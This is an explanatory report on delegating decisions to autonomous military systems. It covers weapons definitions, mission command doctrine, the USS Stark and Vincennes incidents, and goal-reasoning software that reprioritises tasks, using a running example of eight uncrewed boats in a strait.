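# Delegating judgement to autonomous military systems, and the human oversight it requires

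## What is being delegated when a machine chooses between military tasks?

Delegation, in military usage, means giving a subordinate authority to decide within set limits while the commander stays responsible for the result. Armed forces have always needed it because no commander can be everywhere or foresee everything. Many Western forces have made it part of their doctrine through mission command, in which a superior says what to achieve and why, and the subordinate works out how. Machines are now given some of the latitude that only people used to have. Uncrewed boats, aircraft and vehicles can plan routes and point sensors without help, and more advanced ones can also reprioritise, which means changing the order or importance of their tasks mid-mission.

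Machines had a share in military decisions long before the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, goes back to 1916, when the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised that the same mechanism would steer torpedoes. By the 1980s the US Navy had shipboard guns that could detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* explains that an operator switches on a gun of this kind and sets limits for the speed and angle of approach. The gun then searches for, tracks and shoots whatever fits that profile, including friendly aircraft. Engineers developed these systems in the 1970s using linear programming, without AI.

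### Authority, judgement and responsibility

Authority is the right to decide, judgement is choosing what to do when orders and rules do not settle the matter, and responsibility is having to answer for the outcome. A captain who lets a junior officer alter course at night has delegated authority, and the junior officer supplies the judgement. If the ship runs aground, the captain is still responsible.

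*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian military doctrine, which divides command into what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and what a commander does (making decisions and leading). A machine can take over some of what a commander does, but it is much less clear that it can have responsibility, authority or accountability. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, the chain of command is a succession of individuals, so a machine cannot be part of it. When people speak of a machine's "authority", they mean permission that a particular person gave in advance.

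Responsibility stays with people when a machine chooses between military tasks. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations group of government experts negotiating over lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), states that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The White House likewise holds commanders accountable at every level. It is harder to say whether judgement is delegated, because software produces a choice even in situations nobody foresaw, and part of that choice comes from whoever set its goals and weights months before. Whether or not this counts as "judgement", what matters in practice for the commander is that no person makes the choice at the moment it takes effect.

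### Eight boats in a strait

In an invented example that will recur, eight uncrewed boats patrol a strait for six days. Their three tasks are to escort a supply ship, search for mines and watch passing shipping. A team ashore supervises them over a radio link that sometimes fails. The software aboard may move boats between tasks as the situation changes.

Suppose the link is down one night and a boat's sonar picks up something like a mine in a channel that ferries use every morning. The software takes boats off the escort and sends them to search. This may well be the right call, but it puts the ferry passengers' safety ahead of that of the supply ship's crew, and nobody ashore made that decision.

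### Automatic, autonomous and the human's place in the loop

*Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, 2026) sorts uncrewed systems by how they arrive at an action. An automatic system, such as a mine's trigger, responds to a defined input in a way its programmers fixed beforehand. A distant operator makes the decisions for a remote system, though the system may hold its own course between them. An autonomous system interprets its surroundings, evaluates conditions and selects an action towards a programmed goal, and it may respond in ways that nobody explicitly programmed.

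Most equipment combines autonomy with remote control. An autonomous boat may take new instructions by radio every few hours, and a remotely piloted aircraft may fly itself to the area where its pilot takes over. Annett and colleagues therefore want technical documents to identify which functions are autonomous rather than describe the whole vehicle as autonomous. A commander who overestimates a boat's autonomy may send it into jamming that leaves it unable to operate, and one who thinks it is remotely operated may not expect it to pick a target.

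Under NATO's definition, which Schraagen quotes, an autonomous system functions without outside intervention but within parameters that its programming establishes. Schraagen concludes that all autonomy is bounded. For the eight boats, the question is then whether people have fixed the ranking of the three tasks or only the purposes from which the software works out a ranking.

Another set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person can watch the system and stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody has a role once the system is released. The same machine can move between these arrangements within minutes. The team ashore is on the loop while the radio works and out of it when the link fails, regardless of what the manual calls the arrangement. Some weapons are designed to make this change. In the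 interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, published by ChinaTalk, Horowitz describes Ukrainian weapons that can continue to a target by themselves if jamming cuts the data link in the last kilometre.

American policy on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that even Pentagon officials cite this non-existent rule. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had made the same point before the policy's last revision, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

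### A ladder of delegated decisions

Horowitz and Kahn argue that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. One way to answer is to list the decisions a commander can hand over, roughly from the most routine to the most serious.

| Decision | What the system settles | On the eight boats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route | How to reach a place that a person has named | A boat steers round a fishing fleet |
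| Sensor use | Where to look, with what, and for how long | A boat slows down to scan the seabed with sonar |
| Order of tasks | Which assigned task comes first or gets more boats | Boats leave the escort to search for mines, with a return planned |
| Choice of task | Whether to drop an assigned task or take up a new one | Boats stop watching shipping and go to a vessel in distress |
| Choice of target | What to attack | An armed boat singles out one speedboat among several |
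| Use of force | Whether and when to fire | The armed boat fires without asking the team ashore |

The steps are less separate than they look in a table. With only eight boats and six days, a task moved far enough down the order never gets done. Software that reorders tasks can therefore end up choosing which ones are done, without being given any new permission. A system may also be delegated a high step without the one below it. Some weapons, for example, choose when to fire at a target that a person has picked.

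The harm also does not grow evenly from one step to the next. A gun that shoots down a missile over open sea may endanger nobody else, while a poor choice of where to point the sonar can lead to a ferry being sunk.

### The American definition and what it leaves out

Governments and campaigners mostly draw their line at the fifth and sixth steps, target and force. The best-known wording comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive governing such weapons in the American forces. The department counts a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had dropped the adjective, but the change makes little difference because the new glossary defines an operator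 as a person.

In Schraagen's reading of the definition, "once activated" and "further" both imply that somebody switches the weapon on, and a weapon still qualifies if an operator can override it. The definition does not require AI, so the naval guns of the 1970s qualify. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise calls the usual definition broad enough to cover mundane platforms that have existed for decades. According to the Congressional Research Service, the definition is this broad because the department classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, with little regard to technical sophistication. Annett and colleagues instead classify systems by how the machine works, so they call automated missile defence interceptors *automatic*. Neither usage is wrong, but the difference will confuse readers who meet both.

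The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends mostly on the meaning of "select". An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, so a missile that attacks only that formation is semi-autonomous. Naming a model of tank does not count as selecting a target. The Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it finds something of a given class, such as an enemy radar, therefore counts as autonomous. Schraagen considers the difference smaller than it sounds, because people program the target parameters in both cases.

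The directive's exclusions matter more for reprioritisation. It does not cover unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons that rank targets an operator has selected from the senior review that many autonomous weapons must pass.

The directive does not cover the eight boats if they are unarmed. If they carry guns that fire only at targets the team ashore has picked, they are semi-autonomous weapon systems. Leaving the supply ship that night does not affect their classification in either case, because they selected no target. But it did change who was protected, and if an attacker reaches the ship in those hours, that will matter as much to its crew as any decision to fire. The omission is defensible, because the directive is about weapons, and a rule for every machine that might endanger someone by being elsewhere would cover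 most of a fleet. Still, anyone who relies on the definition to find the decisions that need a commander's attention will miss the decision to leave the ship.

The experts at the United Nations came closer. Much of their dispute was about which verbs should define an autonomous weapon. Each added verb can narrow the definition, since a weapon must perform all the listed functions to meet it. In 2025 they disagreed over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The chair then put the word back, according to its *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Another United Nations transcript records that, before the adoption, the chair explained that the characterisation depends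 on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, which is close to the American line.

The December 2025 draft also included a provision, absent from the American definition, that states should ensure such a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. Turkey put on record its understanding that the matching paragraph of the final text still allows autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorised. That reading would matter for armed boats that chose their own targets. Boats that substantially reordered the three tasks would be doing what the draft warns against if the order is a mission parameter, but would stay within their parameters if the parameter is the permission to reorder. The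 text does not apply to unarmed boats under either interpretation.

### Weapons and software that advises

The vocabulary has also caused trouble outside Geneva. Horowitz and Kahn report that this year's rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly over the difference between Anthropic's phrase, "fully autonomous weapons", and the Pentagon's own term. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that nobody knows what Anthropic's phrase means. Even specialists use the terms inconsistently. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a platform, then call Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous in the next sentence.

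In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the department does not appear to have published one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the definitions but otherwise keep them. Bondar and Mande go further and want the definition to also cover the software that assigns targets to drones, because the decision to strike is increasingly made there.

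Their proposal conflicts with a distinction that others want to keep between autonomous weapons and decision support software, which processes information for people who then decide. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date such software to the 1970s and treat it separately from autonomous weapons, drone swarms and logistics programs, arguing that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. Horowitz and Kahn place the software in a targeting process that comes after leaders decide to begin an operation and before operators use weapons, autonomous or otherwise. The software may recommend targets, which people accept or reject, so on this account it is not a weapon system.

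The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Horowitz and Kahn describe software whose output goes to a person, while Bondar and Mande expect that it will soon go straight to the drones. Software gives advice if a person decides whether to act on its output, and otherwise the decision has been delegated to it. For example, a program on a screen ashore gives advice when it suggests moving boats from the escort to the mine search. If the same program runs on the boats and acts on its own suggestions when the radio fails, the commander has delegated the decision. Bondar and Mande's wider definition would still not cover this case, because it too requires the system to select and engage targets.

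## How do armed forces delegate judgement to soldiers, pilots and ship captains?

Long before radio, commanders had to rely on subordinates they could not reach. A general in 1860 might hear nothing for hours from a column he had sent over the next hill, and by then its orders might no longer make sense. Armies therefore told subordinates the purpose of the operation and left much of the rest to them. Navies had even less choice about delegating, since for centuries nobody could reach a captain at sea. Air forces can usually talk to their pilots, and they keep more decisions at headquarters.

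### Mission command

Mission command grew out of Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena in 1806. For decades afterwards, Prussian reformers argued about how to command armies spread over more ground than any general could see. The U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the method to their realisation that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no plan reached with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted orders to contain only essentials. He warned that a commander who kept intervening took over other people's work and soon had more than he could do. After wars with Denmark, Austria and France, the Germans wrote the method into their drill regulations of 1888 under the name *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics.

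Armed forces delegate judgement mainly through the commander's intent, a short statement meant to guide people when their orders no longer fit the situation. In the American version, it may give the operation's purpose, key tasks and end state, meaning the conditions that should exist when the operation is over. Australian doctrine, as quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, lists purpose, method and end state. The purpose has to be broader than the reason for the immediate mission, so that subordinates can see what their own task contributes to. According to the American manual, the statement should be one brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Field Marshal Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma, had others write his operation orders but drafted the paragraph on intention himself.

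Suppose a lieutenant with eight crewed boats had the job in the strait. The commander's intent might be to keep supplies and civilian traffic moving, which requires protecting the supply ship while it is under way and keeping the ferry channel clear of mines. After six days, the ship should have unloaded and the ferries should still be running. The lieutenant would know why the escort and the mine search both matter, though not which takes priority if a possible mine appears. The lieutenant might then leave two boats with the ship, send the others to search and ask the ferry company to delay the morning sailing.

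A commander can check beforehand whether a subordinate has understood the aim. In April 1864 General Grant wrote to General Sherman that he would set out the work to be done but leave the plan of campaign to him, and he asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman restated the aim in his own words, replying that he would go after Johnston's Confederate army and keep it too busy to send troops against Grant.

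Subordinates also have a duty to depart from orders that no longer serve their purpose. Under the U.S. Army manual, they are expected to follow the plan until they see that it no longer suits the situation. They are then "required, not just permitted" to act towards the commander's intent and report when they can. They should consider whether the gain is worth the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. If there is time, they should call the commander, who may know how the change would affect other units. If they cannot get through, or would lose the opportunity by waiting, they must depart from the order. When in doubt they should act, provided the action stays within the intent.

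The manual's example is the night of 9 July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers across Sicily. Small groups tore down communication lines, blocked roads and attacked whatever enemy positions they found, and the most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. Doctrine writers are less likely to choose an example in which a subordinate departs from orders and guesses wrong.

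The latitude people get also depends on the operation. An air assault needs aircraft and troops to arrive in a precise sequence, so commanders control the landing tightly. They leave far more to the units in a pursuit. The manual has commanders weigh factors including training, trust, the rules of engagement and how ambiguous the legal and ethical questions are.

Armed forces do not always work this way in practice. Hepworth and colleagues cite research that found considerable differences in how Western forces apply mission command, though most claim to follow it. While the US Army was revising the manual, Joint Base Langley-Eustis quoted General Townsend, a senior American officer, as admitting that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere".

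### The soldier

A Marine platoon may choose how to carry out its mission within the limits set by the mission order, the commander's intent, the law of armed conflict, the unit's standing procedures and the rules of engagement (Cherry and Johnson, *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and against whom soldiers may use force. The American standing rules use two tests, hostile act and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces or people they protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" need not mean instantaneous. At a checkpoint, shots from a car are a hostile act. If a car speeds up towards the barrier after the guards have shouted and waved, a guard has a few seconds to judge whether the driver shows hostile intent or is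 just frightened or has bad brakes.

The tests do not apply to a force that a senior authority has declared hostile. Soldiers may attack its members once they have identified them, whatever those members are doing. Self-defence is always available. American unit commanders have an obligation as well as a right to exercise it, but they may restrict how individual members of their unit defend themselves.

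A soldier must also refuse a manifestly unlawful order. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, so a soldier who disobeys takes a risk. The presumption does not cover an order that plainly directs a crime, and obedience is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known that the order was unlawful. Lieutenant William Calley argued that he was following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in 1968, but a court-martial convicted him of murder and the appeal courts upheld the conviction. Unlike the duty to depart from an outdated order, this duty leaves the soldier nothing to weigh, because no military purpose makes killing prisoners acceptable.

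### The pilot

U.S. Air Force doctrine shares most of the Army's principles, but it calls for mission-type orders "when appropriate", and much of a pilot's work leaves little room for them. Because many aircraft share the same tankers and airspace, a headquarters must plan each day's flights in a single air tasking order that gives crews their missions, times and often their targets.

A pilot attacking close to friendly troops needs clearance from a trained controller, who is often on the ground with the troops. In the strictest form of American control, the controller watches the aircraft and the target and clears each attack separately. In the loosest form, the controller gives one clearance that covers several attacks within stated limits, and the pilot decides when to make them. The controller might choose this form when the target area is well away from friendly troops.

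Stopping an attack takes less authority than starting one. The controller can call an abort over the radio, and the pilot can break off without asking permission if, for instance, the building does not match the description or a bus has turned into the road.

Headquarters can also retask an aircraft in flight to help troops in trouble or hit a target that has just appeared. The crew report their fuel and weapons and may say they cannot do the new job, but they do not normally decide which job matters more. Crews have more freedom on armed reconnaissance. They search an assigned area and choose which targets to attack under their rules of engagement, though somebody else still chooses the task.

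### The ship captain

Under U.S. Navy Regulations, a captain's responsibility for the ship is absolute, and delegating authority does not reduce it. While the captain sleeps, an officer of the deck runs the ship from the bridge. On a warship, a tactical action officer also runs the combat information centre, where the crew monitor radar and control the weapons.

A ship's captain gives the officers of the deck standing orders, which apply on every watch, and adds night orders before going to bed. Much of both concerns when to call the captain, for example if another vessel will pass within a set distance or if visibility drops. An officer who has to turn at once to avoid a collision turns first and calls the captain afterwards.

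In air defence, the commander responsible for an area decides in advance how sure ships and missile batteries must be before they fire, and sets this as a weapons control state.

| State | Aircraft identified as hostile | Aircraft nobody has identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire |
| Weapons tight | May fire | May fire only in self-defence |
| Weapons hold | May fire only in self-defence or on a direct order | May fire only in self-defence or on a direct order |

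Changing the weapons control state moves the danger from one group to another. A friendly or civilian aircraft with a broken radio is at risk under weapons free, while the ship's crew are at risk under weapons hold because they may recognise an attack too late.

Naval forces also use command by negation, in which a subordinate announces an action and carries it out unless the superior forbids it. In an American naval group, one officer may run air defence for all the ships this way while the admiral listens and steps in when necessary. The U.S. Army manual similarly recommends that subordinates report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander refuses. Subordinates can then act without waiting for an answer, but silence counts as consent even when the superior is busy, has not understood or is off the air. A radio failure therefore doesn't stop a subordinate working by negation,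 as it would one who needs permission.

### Decisions that superiors keep

Under the Army manual, commanders identify the decisions they will not delegate. The clearest example is the use of nuclear weapons. Only the president can order American forces to use them, so no soldier, pilot or captain may do so based on their own interpretation of the president's intent. This rule has had exceptions. President Eisenhower authorized some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him.

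Armed forces withhold other authority above a threshold. Before a planned air strike, staff estimate how many civilians it is likely to kill, and a high estimate sends the decision to a more senior officer or to a minister. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American air commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld approved all of them. The threshold may still have discouraged planners from proposing others, and it meant that a named, senior person made the decision.

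A limit of this kind applies however good the subordinate is, so an excellent pilot has no more right than a poor one to accept 40 civilian deaths. Part of the reason is that, according to the manual, higher commanders should deal with as much of the risk as they can, including ethical risk, to avoid forcing unnecessary risk decisions on their subordinates.

### Why commanders accept the risk

Commanders cannot be certain how subordinates will use the discretion they have. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, observes that soldiers have always exercised autonomous judgement in battle and that training cannot guarantee they will obey the law. Corn argues that armed forces send them anyway because training and responsible command make lawful conduct probable enough.

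Some of this confidence comes from institutions. Mark McCallum gives the example of military aviation in The Forge, an Australian defence publication. An air force sets recruitment standards, trains its aircrew, grades their qualifications and keeps testing whether their skills are current. A senior officer can therefore trust a pilot they have never met with an aircraft.

Delegation also depends on personal trust. According to the U.S. Army manual, there are few shortcuts to trust, which grows through shared experience, and commanders give more authority to people whose judgement they have seen at work. But the manual also says that in a large war, where units come and go quickly, commanders will have to assume a basic level of competence in people they hardly know.

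Reporting lets a commander correct a bad choice before it does more damage, and over time it shows how a subordinate thinks. Punishment gives the subordinate a personal stake in the outcome, but too much of it teaches people to ask permission for everything, so the manual tells commanders to support subordinates who make honest mistakes in training. It also quotes its 1941 predecessor, which said inaction deserved "more severe censure than an error of judgment". All these safeguards depend on people having habits, loyalties, and careers they could lose, which is one reason to doubt that a machine could simply take a subordinate's place.

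### USS Stark, 1987

In May 1987, the American frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf while Iran and Iraq were attacking each other's shipping. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's inquiry, in the file released by the U.S. Navy (2018), quotes the ship's rules of engagement. Commanders had to take all possible measures to protect their units and could act against an imminent threat. The rules also included a statement that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". The ship had been briefed that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

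At about 8.15 on the evening of 17 May, the captain heard that an Iraqi fighter was flying south and told the tactical action officer to watch it closely. Shortly before nine he went to his cabin. At 9.03 the fighter was 43 nautical miles away, a little beyond the 38-mile nominal range of its Exocet missiles. A radar operator asked to send the standard warning and the officer replied, "No, wait". Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody in the combat information centre noticed. By the time the officer saw the turn, at about 9.07, the pilot was launching the first missile. The officer had somebody call the captain, who did not answer in his cabin and was not on the bridge. The first radio warning went out at 9.08. The Stark had fired no weapons by the time two missiles hit it, the first at 9.09 and the second within about half a minute. The attack killed 37 sailors.

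The crew of the USS *Stark* had the authority to act. The captain had certified the tactical action officer in writing. The ship's second-in-command had written authority to direct that officer in an emergency and was in the room, waiting to discuss an administrative matter, but he did not ask what was going on. The weapons control position was empty until the last two minutes. The sailor who operated the close-in gun had gone to the toilet, and the gun was on standby throughout. The captain and the watch had different understandings of which state of readiness he had set. A lookout saw the missile coming, but the warning never reached the tactical action officer, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

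Sharp concluded that the crew could have defended the ship without taking the first hit if they had used its combat system properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Unnamed officials had earlier said that Sharp recommended a court-martial for the captain, according to the newspaper's *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*. The Navy let the captain and the weapons officer resign instead.

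Within days of the Stark incident, the message to American warships in the Gulf was "defend yourselves", according to The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987). The admiral in charge insisted that the rules were unchanged and that his ships were not there to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately. The rules were later revised to stress that commanders need not wait for someone to shoot at them, although the old rules had not required them to wait either.

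### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), from the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, shows two forms of delegation within a quarter of an hour. Captain Rogers asked permission before firing on the boats, and his superiors agreed about two minutes later, after having him confirm that the boats were not leaving. When an aircraft approached, the ship instead announced that it would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, and asked whether the task force commander concurred. The commander agreed but told the ship to give a warning first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check what the ship was telling him.

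The aircraft was an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, climbing normally inside its air corridor, but Rogers was receiving reports on his ship that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used, and the investigators thought an operator had probably picked up a military aircraft's identification signal from the ground there and attributed it to the airliner. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

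Rogers had approval to fire at 20 miles but did not. Then a sailor at a console began calling out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although the ship's system showed the aircraft climbing the whole time. Rogers fired when it was about 10 miles away, less than four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat, and 290 people died.

The senior air-defence adviser, who sat beside Rogers, could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he told the inquiry that he had "reacted to people" he had worked with and considered reliable. Navy medical officers suggested that the sailor, convinced he was watching an attack, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Rogers preferred spoken reports to the console because his operators were better trained to read it. General Crist, the regional commander, noted that Rogers ran his control room by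 negation, which made him depend even more on what his adviser told him. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer into that adviser's seat and left an inexperienced one in the old post, which removed a check that might have caught the false reports. Mission command depends on trust between people who have trained together, and here that trust helped the error reach the captain unchallenged.

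The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought that the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at that height could still have attacked, and he saw "no other prudent or responsible course" for Rogers. Fogarty also defended Rogers, but wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's combat system.

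The captain of USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles away, followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He considered its course, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and what earlier flights had done. Another captain with much of the same information could therefore reach a different conclusion, although the comparison is not quite fair to Rogers because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and the Sides was not in a gunfight.

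Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, and the defence secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. These findings came from the military's investigation of itself, and part of the background later needed correcting. The crew had said in their warnings that the ship was in international waters, but Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters.

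The sensors on both the Stark and the Vincennes tracked the aircraft correctly, and the rules allowed each captain to act. The Stark's officers lost their careers for not using that authority, while Rogers kept command of the Vincennes after using his on a mistaken understanding of the situation. This matches the 1941 manual, which treated failing to act as worse than acting in error. The inquiry into the Vincennes recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but it listed the attack on the Stark among the considerations behind Rogers's decision to fire.

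## How does an autonomous system change its own mission priorities?

The officers on the Stark and the Vincennes had to notice that something had changed, work out what it meant and decide whether it mattered more than what they were already doing. Software that reprioritises goes through similar steps, using rules and numbers that people wrote beforehand. The study of programs that can select and change their own objectives is called goal reasoning. In *Goal Reasoning*, Aha (2018) recommends the approach for machines whose operators are sometimes out of reach and whose surroundings are too varied for designers to list the right goal for every situation.

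### From a surprise to a new goal

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced the best-known method, goal-driven autonomy, with a program that ran a ship in a US Navy training simulator. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) describes a scenario in which the ship was carrying cargo when a severe storm broke. The program added the goals of finding shelter and rescuing people from a sinking ship.

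On a boat escorting the supply ship through the strait, the cycle would run like this:

1. The planner works out a series of actions and predicts what the sensors should show after each one, for example a clear seabed in the ferry channel.
2. The software compares the prediction with the actual readings. Sonar shows an object in the channel, which is a discrepancy.
3. The software searches for a cause that would account for the object. It could be a mine or a lost anchor.
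4. It proposes a goal in response, here to examine the object.
5. It ranks the new goal against the ones it already has.
6. It makes a new plan for whichever goal comes out on top, with new predictions, and the cycle starts again.

Most surprises at sea don't matter, so the software also needs a way to ignore those that don't. *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, by Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, describes a simulated underwater vehicle that had to clear mines from two marked areas in a shipping lane. On its way there, the vehicle detected an unexpected mine outside the lane. No ships would pass over it, and the software did not change its goals. Later the vehicle detected another mine between the two areas, inside the lane. The software added the goal of removing it and switched to a plan for doing so. The software treated the two mines differently because the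 researchers had written a pattern by hand that applied only to mines in the lane.

These patterns can also take a machine well beyond its original job. Under one of them, a vehicle sent to clear mines would attribute an unexpected mine to an enemy submarine and set out to apprehend the enemy vessel. This would be a new task, not just a reordering of existing ones. Kondrakunta and colleagues acknowledge that a correct set of goals has no recognised definition outside a particular problem. For now, the people who write the patterns decide what counts as correct.

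Much of this work has been done only in simulators, but Aha's group also ran a goal-reasoning program aboard a 19-kilogram underwater vehicle at a naval test site in Chesapeake Bay. The vehicle had to survey an area, as it might when looking for mines, and then return. During the survey, the researchers simulated a passing boat. Engine noise alone did not change the vehicle's goal. The program's rules treated active sonar pings as the sign of a hostile boat searching for the vehicle, so the pings produced a high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point, where the vehicle circled until the boat had gone. The vehicle responded correctly in all six trials in the water, half of them with a hostile boat, and in 25 earlier simulated runs. The researchers had defined retreat as the correct response, so the trials are evidence that the cycle works on a real vehicle but provide little evidence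 on whether retreating was wise.

### How the weights settle the choice

The Chesapeake Bay vehicle simply pursued the goal with the highest priority number. Other systems calculate how much each option would gain or lose.

Suppose that planners ashore have given the escort a weight of 10 and the mine search a weight of 6. The boat's software estimates that if the boat leaves, the supply ship's chance of getting through falls from 0.95 to 0.90. It also estimates that examining the object would raise the chance of finding a mine from 0.2 to 0.5. All these numbers are invented, but the method is a standard one:

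- Loss from leaving the escort: 10 × (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.5
- Gain from examining the object: 6 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.8

The gain is larger, so the boat leaves.

The weighted calculation multiplies each task's weight by the difference the boat can make to that task. Moving the boat takes 5 percentage points from the escort and adds 30 to the search, so the boat leaves even though the escort has the higher weight. It would stay only if the escort's weight were more than 36, since 36 × 0.05 is 1.8, the weighted gain to the search. An officer who had seen only the weights might well have predicted that the boat would stay, and the simple ranking used in Chesapeake Bay would have put the escort first.

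Whoever chose the weights of 10 and 6 made most of the judgement before the software did any arithmetic, because those weights set how much danger to the supply ship was acceptable for the sake of finding a mine. At those weights, finding one mine offsets a fall of 60 percentage points in the ship's chance of getting through. The planners may never have considered the trade-off in those terms, and might have chosen other numbers if they had.

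Aha describes a program that flew simulated uncrewed aircraft as wingmen to a human fighter pilot. Floyd, Karneeb and colleagues tested it in *A Goal Reasoning Agent for Controlling UAVs in Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat*, in fights where aircraft fire missiles with a range of about 50 kilometres. The designers gave the program a list of "desires", such as keeping the aircraft safe or disrupting enemy movements. Each desire has a formula that scores the situation from 0 to 1 and a weight for how critical the desire is. In 200 four-against-four fights with an older program that former fighter pilots had helped to design, the new program won 165 and lost 5.

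The program also changed goals about five times as often as a version that reacted only to incoming missiles, most often because a prediction in its plan had failed. Pilots who led these aircraft in the simulator reported that their workload fell, so the frequent changes do not seem to have bothered them. A human pilot could override the program's goal at any time, which the team ashore cannot do when its radio is down.

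McKenney and Ruml think a separate stage for goal reasoning is unnecessary. They express every preference as a numerical penalty and have a planner keep the total as low as possible. In their simulation, a navy ship protects cargo ships from hidden submarines. Losing a cargo ship adds 80 to the total, losing the navy ship adds 40 and each move adds 1. Before every move, the program generates 30 possible arrangements of the submarines, plans ahead in each one and takes the move with the lowest average penalty. Over 200 random maps, the program did better than ships on fixed patrols and ships that went to help after an attack. The navy ship also began to patrol, although nobody had programmed it to.

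They also question the earlier evidence for goal reasoning, which came partly from removing that component and finding that performance fell. They point out that an engine stops when a mechanic takes out its carburettor, but other engines work well without one. The objection is fair, though their own test used a small grid and gave the ship unlimited time to calculate each move.

For a commander, the two designs differ mainly in how easy they are to inspect. A person can read the goals and rules in goal-driven autonomy. With a pure planner, a person can read the costs but has to run the program to find out what behaviour they produce. People choose the numbers in both designs. With costs of 80 for losing the cargo ship and 40 for losing the navy ship, McKenney and Ruml would expect the navy ship to sacrifice itself if only one could survive the last move. That may be sensible for an uncrewed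 vessel, but if the navy ship had a crew, whoever set its cost at 40 would have made a decision about their lives.

### Hard limits

However heavily a priority is weighted, large enough gains on other priorities can outweigh it. A hard limit works differently, because the software rejects every plan that breaks it before comparing the rest. If the limit is that two boats must always stay with the supply ship, the software rejects any plan that leaves fewer than two there, however many suspicious objects appear.

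*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tests limits of this kind, which it calls directives. In one simulation, a user sends aircraft to destinations while danger zones disappear and reappear elsewhere on the map. Before each step, the software checks whether the aircraft is in a forbidden zone or about to enter one. If so, one version stops and waits for a new command, while another searches for a different step that avoids the zone and still leads towards the destination. Neither version broke a directive, though the second did not always reach its destination in the way the user expected.

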